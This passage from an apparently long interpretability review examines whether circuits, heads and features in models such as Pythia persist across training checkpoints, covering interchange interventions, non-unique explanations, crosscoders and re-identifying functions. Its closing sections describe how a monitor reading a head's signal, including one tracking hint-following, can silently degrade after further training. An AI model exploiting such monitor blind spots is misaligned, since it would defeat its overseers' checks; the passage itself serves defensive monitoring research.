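The flexible mapping succeeds because even a random network's activations usually contain enough information to identify the prompt. A powerful mapping can compute the order of the names from that information and then choose activations that lead the network to output the required name, so the mapping in effect carries out the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with the network under some mapping. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that every layer preserves all the information about the input,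 and that for any given output, each layer has some activations that produce it. The proof doesn't guarantee that the mapping can be learned from limited data, but the scores in the IOI experiments come from prompts that weren't used for fitting.

Linear mappings came close to perfect IIA only at the end of training, roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This doesn't establish that the algorithm was changing until then, because a model that often gets ordinary IOI prompts wrong will also give the wrong output after many swaps. IIA is therefore hard to interpret until accuracy has levelled off.

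Researchers disagree about how flexible the mapping between a computation and a network should be. Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementing a computation relative to a chosen class of mappings, so any claim that a network implements a computation has to specify the class. They knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable of this kind non-linearly, though small recurrent networks can. Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. If they are right, linear IIA could fall between two checkpoints just because the model had started to store the same variable non-linearly.

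For now, linear mappings seem the better choice for studying training, because a test that uses them can fail. But Geiger and colleagues found that even a rotation could raise IIA in a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. As controls, a study of Pythia should therefore fit the same kind of mapping to a random model of the same size, and fit at least one rival algorithm at every checkpoint. The high-level model also needs enough detail to distinguish the algorithms in question. If it has only one variable for the order of the names, it can't reveal a switch from induction heads to duplicate-token heads, because both let the model work out the order.

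### Several algorithms can fit one network

More than one algorithm can meet the criteria, even when every mapping can be inspected. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

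The researchers first searched all the possible subnetworks for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit by trying to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron so that the gates matched the activations. On average, a circuit had about 536 valid assignments, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms had mappings with an IIA of 100%, for a total of 159 after the researchers discarded redundant ones. The network's behaviour, circuits and IIA scores therefore did not determine which algorithm it used or where in the network it did so.

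One circuit in a second network of the same design has 24 valid interpretations. In one, the output neuron reverses the value of the first neuron in the layer before it and does not depend on the second. In another, it copies the second and does not depend on the first. Both fit because the first neuron is active when the answer is "false" and the second when it is "true". Swapping activations can rule out some interpretations, but four of 56 logical formulas for XOR still aligned perfectly with this second network.

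Some of the alternatives differ only at a fine level of description. One of the four formulas is "not (both or neither)", which differs from "at least one, and not both" mainly in where the negation goes. If those two count as the same algorithm, the raw counts overstate how many distinct algorithms there are. But a difference in which neuron determines the answer is harder to dismiss.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also learns far more tasks, so it isn't clear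 whether it would have more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem. They caution that none of these networks is a transformer trained on text.

### What this means for a claim of persistence

Suppose algorithms A and B both fit a model perfectly at an early checkpoint and at a late one. A researcher who tests only A will report that it persisted, although the model may have used B throughout or switched between them. If one team finds A at the early checkpoint and another finds B at the late one, their combined results will appear to show a change that may not have happened.

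Testing the same list of candidates at every checkpoint is safer. If candidate algorithm A fits an early checkpoint but clearly fails at a later one, with the same kind of mapping and no loss of accuracy, the computation or its encoding has changed. If A fits at both checkpoints, the researcher can conclude only that the model stayed within the set of algorithms that the tests can't tell apart from A. New prompts, such as the IOI prompts that repeat "Mary", can make that set smaller.

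Méloux and colleagues consider the argument that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Similarly, an explanation of a circuit may be good enough if it lets researchers predict and control the model's behavior.

This reply works well for training if the claim of persistence is reworded to match. "The model ran the same algorithm throughout" becomes "the same description correctly predicted the effects of new prompts and interventions at every checkpoint". Researchers can test the second claim directly, and it is enough for someone who wants to know whether an old analysis still applies after more training. However, two descriptions that agree on every prompt tested so far may disagree on others, and then it matters which one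 is right.

### Comparing models without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two models share an algorithm without first identifying it. They call a model an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation explains it, and they call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same implementations. This definition avoids having to choose among the many interpretations of a single circuit.

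Nobody can list every implementation, so their algorithm, Congruity, samples some:

1. Find the components of each model that don't matter for the task, and ablate some of them to make variants. The variants should still use the original model's algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear function can predict one model's activations from another's, in both directions. A smaller error means more similar models.
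3. Check whether a variant of the first model is at least as similar to another variant of the first model as it is to a variant of the second. Do the same with the two models exchanged.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and count the number of comparisons, $s$, in which the answer is yes.

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Over $n$ repetitions there are $2n$ comparisons, and $s$ is the number in which a variant is closer to its own model. If the two models use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, so $s$ is about $n$ and the score is near 1. If it always happens, $s$ is $2n$ and the score is 0. With 100 repetitions and $s = 130$, the score is 0.7.

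Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and the other two count or look for duplicates. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. The score therefore seems to reflect degrees of similarity, which is useful because whether two computations count as the same algorithm depends on the level of description.

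The researchers then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes on IOI, making ten variants of each by ablating heads outside its circuit. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. This matches the finding that copy suppression heads help Pythia on IOI and hurt GPT-2. However, the Pythia models also share their training data and most of their design, so their activations may be similar for reasons unrelated to IOI. The researchers also couldn't explain some exceptions, such as an unexpectedly high score between Pythia-160m and GPT-2 Medium.

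In a third experiment, they compared two tasks within GPT-2: naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token of ordinary text. The score averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

Their mathematical results show why the method works less well for broad descriptions. Let $\kappa$ be the greatest distance between any two implementations of an interpretation. For two interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$,

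$$d(A_1, A_2) \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error terms}$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of implementations, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the activations of the two models. Similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only if both values of $\kappa$ are small. The implementations of "Suppress the repeated name, copy the other" differ greatly from one another, so its $\kappa$ is large and the guarantee is weak. Sun and Toneva also note that the level at which Congruity compares two models depends entirely on which interventions produce the variants.

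None of their experiments compares checkpoints from one training run. The method looks well suited to this comparison because it doesn't need labels for heads or an agreed list of steps. The main obstacle is that neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so their activations would be similar even if the algorithm had begun to change. More distant checkpoints might differ in ways unrelated to the task.

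A good first trial would be a case where the algorithm is known to change, such as the two-layer model of Singh and colleagues that switched from copying labels from context to recalling them from memory. The score between early and late checkpoints should be low there. If it were just as low for Pythia-160m on IOI before and after L4 H6 lost its copy score, the method would be measuring general drift or the change of heads, and could not test whether the algorithm persists.

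## Identifying features and mechanisms by function instead of by head

Judged by its copy score, L4 H6 was a name mover in Pythia-160m only from about step 2,000 to about step 14,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Labels for a head's function should therefore specify the checkpoint as well as the model, and anyone who works with a later checkpoint has to check that the head still has that function. The description "some head copies the remaining name" stays true for longer, but researchers need to know which head to ablate, so they also need a way to find the head that has the function at the checkpoint they are studying.

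### The feature, the head and the neurons

A claim that a mechanism persisted usually covers several things, which can persist to different degrees. In Pythia-1b's agreement circuit, neurons write a feature, the subject's grammatical number, and a head carries it to the last word. The feature persisted during training but the leading head did not. The neurons mostly persisted, at least after the early set had shrunk.

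The direction in which the model stores a feature can change too. If the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural along one direction at step 5,000 and along another at the end of training, the feature has persisted, but a monitor that reads only the old direction will stop working.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. These correspondences can also describe a change within one model. The last column shows how they apply to the handover in Pythia-1b, which Trott did not discuss.

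| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | L15 H7 early and L13 H7 late |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what they do | yes: both carry the subject's number to the last word |
| Developmental | when they form | no: L15 H7 led by step 2,000, L13 H7 by step 18,000 |
| Positional | their layer or relative depth | roughly: two layers apart out of 16 |
| Relational | how they interact with other components | partly: both read from the subject, but only L13 H7 has neurons after it |
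| Configurational | the region or structure of their weights | unknown |

Trott thinks two circuits probably need to correspond only in function to count as doing the same thing. Other kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case or show how the circuits differ. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives a causal example of functional correspondence, in which removing each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.

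To test timing and position, Trott examined heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The score for head $h$ is its average attention to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to the one before it. In all four model sizes, the highest score in the model rose sharply at around step 1,000. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models rose slightly earlier and reached higher scores. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, these heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

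The correlations probably overstate how closely the timing agrees, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. At most four of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000. Trott also plotted the highest score in each model, whichever head had it, so the curve would stay level if one head lost the pattern while another gained it. The result is good evidence that the attention pattern appears on a similar schedule in every run, but it doesn't show whether the pattern moves between heads, or what the heads contribute to the output, since Trott measured only where they attend.

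### Heads in independently trained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared individual heads between models that differ only in their random seed. They trained 50 copies of each of 24 small designs, with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each of two designs the size of GPT-2 small.

To find how stable a head is, they compared its attention pattern with that of every head in the same layer of another copy. They averaged the cosine similarity over 100 prompts, kept the best match, and then averaged over all the other copies:

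$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m} \max_{j}\, \bar{s}(h, j_n)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $m$ is the copy that contains head $h$, and $\bar{s}(h, j_n)$ is the average similarity between $h$ and head $j$ of copy $n$. A stability of 1 means that every other copy has a head with the same attention pattern in the same layer, even if the head's index differs.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer model, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, and deeper models had a larger dip. Bali and colleagues also found that heads within a middle layer differ more from each other than heads within an early or late layer. If all the heads in a layer are similar, any of them will have a good match in another copy of the model, so part of the dip may come from the matching method. Subtracting the average match from the best match would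 help separate stability from this effect.

Weight decay made heads more stable. When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, stability rose clearly in the eight- and twelve-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. The stability measure matches heads regardless of their number, so this result is compatible with the toy example in which weight decay did not determine which of two heads carried out a function.

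The residual stream was more similar between copies than the heads were. However, Bali and colleagues measured its similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, so the values are not on the same scale as those for heads. The measure also ignores rotation, so two models could have a perfect score even if they stored every feature along a different direction. A monitor built on a direction from one model would then fail in the other.

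Comparisons between runs give only indirect evidence about change within a run. Differences between finished models imply that training can reach several arrangements of heads, but each model might have kept the same arrangement since that arrangement formed. Finished models might also match because they all went through the same changes. The runs were short, too. The small designs trained on 2 billion tokens and the largest on 9 billion, whereas L4 H6 in Pythia-160m lost its copy score at about 30 billion.

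The matching method would be more informative if researchers applied it to two checkpoints of one run and let heads match across layers. They could then see whether L4 H6 at the earlier checkpoint most closely matches L4 H6 or a different head at the later one.

### Following features with crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder describes activations without reference to heads. It learns a large dictionary of directions, each meant to represent one feature, and rebuilds every activation from a few of them. Training a separate dictionary at each checkpoint would mean matching features across checkpoints instead of heads. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out*, dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features.

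A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160m and Pythia-6.9b, using one middle layer of each. If $a^t(x)$ is the activation for token $x$ at checkpoint $t$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_t E^t a^t(x) + b\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{a}^t(x) = D^t f(x) + c^t$$

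The encoders $E^t$ combine the activations from all checkpoints into one set of feature values, $f(x)$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. Each checkpoint's decoder, $D^t$, reconstructs that checkpoint's activation from these values. The terms $b$ and $c^t$ are constant offsets. Every feature has a column in each decoder. The column's direction shows how the model represents the feature at that checkpoint, and its length measures how strongly the feature is present. A penalty during training pushes the length towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed.

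Most features that developed during training began to form around step 1,000. Their directions turned sharply at about the same time, ending up nearly at right angles to their previous ones. They then rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled the directions they had after the turn. A direction found after step 1,000 is therefore a reasonable starting point for finding the same feature later, though the researcher should measure it again.

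Ge and colleagues report that most features persisted for more than 60% of checkpoints. This percentage could refer to all 32 checkpoints or only to those from the point when a feature formed. The difference matters because 20 of the 32 come before step 10,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 could be present at 21 checkpoints. It could last for 60% of those and still disappear after step 34,000, less than a quarter of the way through training, but to reach 60% of all 32 it would have to last almost to the end.

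In Pythia-6.9b, features related to induction appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, although Yin and Steinhardt had found induction heads in Pythia models at about step 1,000. So a feature connected with a function can form long after the first heads that perform that function.

The features that matter for a task can also change while accuracy stays level. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia-1b, they compared checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. They estimated how much removing each feature would weaken the preference for the right verb, then computed each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

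$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|e_c|}{|e_1| + |e_2| + |e_3|}$$

Here $e_c$ is the feature's estimated effect at checkpoint $c$. A feature for plural nouns for people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. The most important features were mainly shared between the last two checkpoints, but many others belonged almost entirely to one of the two. The late preposition feature may be related to the growing amount of information about grammatical number that L13 H7 took from the preposition in the same model, though neither study tested this.

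Crosscoders avoid naming heads, but they bring assumptions of their own:

- A feature has the same value at every checkpoint apart from its strength. If the set of words that activates it slowly changes, the crosscoder may split it into two features, one fading as the other grows. Ge and colleagues saw splitting only rarely.
- Researchers have to decide when a feature belongs to only some checkpoints. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders don't enforce this during training, so researchers judge it afterwards from the relative lengths of the decoder columns.
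- Shares can hide a reversal. With two checkpoints, a feature with an effect of 0.4 at the first and −0.4 at the second has a share of 0.5 at both and looks stable.
- A crosscoder trained on one layer can't follow a function into another layer, and it doesn't identify the component that writes a feature.

Bayazit and colleagues add that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose and that their gradient-based estimates are not strictly causal. The approach could also help with further training after the main run. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses it to track the decoder directions of features across a series of models trained on one task after another.

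### Changes in the readout

He, Shen and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout, the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits. The logit of a token is $h \cdot w$, where $h$ is the final residual stream after normalisation and $w$ is the token's row in the readout. Between two checkpoints it changes by

$$\Delta\ell = \Delta h \cdot w + h \cdot \Delta w + \Delta h \cdot \Delta w$$

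The logit can therefore change even when $h$ does not. At step 1,000, Pythia-1b gives "is" a higher logit than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If researchers keep the same $h$ but use the readout from the end of training, "are" gets the higher logit.

He, Shen and colleagues point out that the copy and succession scores used to identify heads also pass through the readout, so a change in the readout can change a head's scores. In Pythia, the readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. L4 H6 acquired its copy score at about 1.4%, so the readout may have contributed to the rise. It is less likely to have caused the fall at about 10%. A change in the readout alone should also have affected other name movers.

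### Units that span several heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention heads with much smaller units. Each attention layer of Pythia-160m has 12 heads. For each layer, they trained about 6,000 units to reproduce the layer's output, with only 64 active for any token. Each unit writes along a single direction.

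About a quarter of the units were spread over several of the original heads. One of these units performs induction only for the word "you" and is split almost equally between L5 H0 and L5 H7. If further training changed the split to 10% in L5 H0 and 90% in L5 H7, a list of the heads involved might no longer include L5 H0, even though the unit would still exist.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights of a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

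$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. Training favours sets of pieces in which only a few are needed for any given input. Removing any combination of the others should leave the model's output unchanged, even when the combination is chosen to change the output as much as possible.

In layer 1 of this model, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads, including L1 H1, which looks like an ordinary previous-token head. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced this attention in every head where it had been strong. These heads seemed to read mostly different information from the tokens they attended to, so the label "previous-token head" describes where a head attends but not what information it moves.

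A function can also occupy only part of a head. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular value decomposition to separate L9 H6, one of the IOI name movers in GPT-2 small, into directions with different functions. Training could change one of these directions and leave the head's other functions intact.

The units that He, Wang and colleagues trained share query and key weights in groups of 64, so they are not fully independent. Most of the units are inactive. The method treats each layer separately, so it can't represent a function that moves between layers. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a model uses only a few of its pieces at a time, and they have applied their method only to a small language model.

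Neither method by itself can match components across training checkpoints. If researchers decomposed each checkpoint separately, unit 500 at one checkpoint would not necessarily correspond to unit 500 at the next. They would need to decompose several checkpoints jointly, as a crosscoder does for activations.

### An ablation, an edit and a monitor after further training

Suppose a developer finds that L15 H7 carries the subject's number in Pythia-1b at step 2,000, builds tools on that finding, and then continues training. The handover measurements suggest what would happen to those tools, although Yao and colleagues did not test any.

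Ablating L15 H7 at step 2,000 would have removed about half of the agreement gap or more. Ablating it at the end of training would probably have little effect on agreement, but it would damage any other function the head had acquired.

An edit to the head's weights could fail because further training reverses it or because L13 H7 takes over and bypasses it. If the edit makes predictions worse, gradient descent will tend to restore the lost behaviour, so the edit could speed up the change.

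A monitor that reads the subject's number from L15 H7 would receive a weaker signal as the handover went on. If a monitor tracked undesirable behaviour, such as a model following a misleading hint, the developer could mistake a low reading for a sign that the behaviour had stopped. Regularly running test prompts that reliably produce the behaviour would expose the fault.

Reading the feature from the residual stream after layer 15 would be safer, because the signal would be there whether L15 H7 or L13 H7 had written it. The developer would still have to refit the direction from time to time.

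The more the weights have changed, the more checking is necessary. The heads behind hint-following kept much of their effect after fine-tuning on about 200 examples, so retesting the original heads may be enough after such a small change. After billions of tokens of further pretraining, the developer should search the whole model again.

### Finding the function again

A full search could follow these steps:

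1. Define the function without naming a head, for example "attends from the last word to the remaining name and raises its logit". Choose the prompts, scores and thresholds before looking at the new checkpoint.
2. Score every head in every layer at both the old and the new checkpoint. If a score passes through the readout, compute it a second time with the same readout for both.
3. Ablate the old head and the best candidates at both checkpoints, and compare the effects with those of random heads from the same layers. Use path patching to check whether the candidates still feed the same later components.
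4. Look for heads that the screen misses. Ablate every head in turn, whatever its score, because a former induction head can still matter for induction after losing its pattern. Then ablate groups of heads, since backups can hide the importance of any one of them.
5. Repeat the selection on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and at neighbouring checkpoints, so that a head close to a threshold doesn't count as lost.
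6. Attach the tool to whatever the search has found. Test its effect on behaviour, and check that the old head works normally without it.

This takes little compute in a small model. Pythia-160m has 144 heads, so ablating each one separately means running the prompts 144 times per checkpoint. The researcher can save each head's effect on every prompt and resample those values without running the model again. Testing groups takes more compute because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so it makes sense to begin with whole layers and the candidates from the screen.

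The results of the ablations suggest what to do next:

| Old head's effect | Effects of other heads | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| about the same | about the same | the function has stayed | keep the tool where it is |
| smaller | one is much larger | the function has moved | move the tool |
| smaller | several are slightly larger | the function has spread out | use a group of heads, or read the feature from the residual stream |
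| smaller | none is larger, but behaviour is unchanged | redundant heads, MLPs or a different algorithm | ablate larger groups and try new prompts |

Even if one head has clearly taken over, several algorithms might satisfy the definition in step 1. If a monitor's purpose depends on how the model reaches its answer, the developer should also test it on prompts for which those algorithms give different answers.
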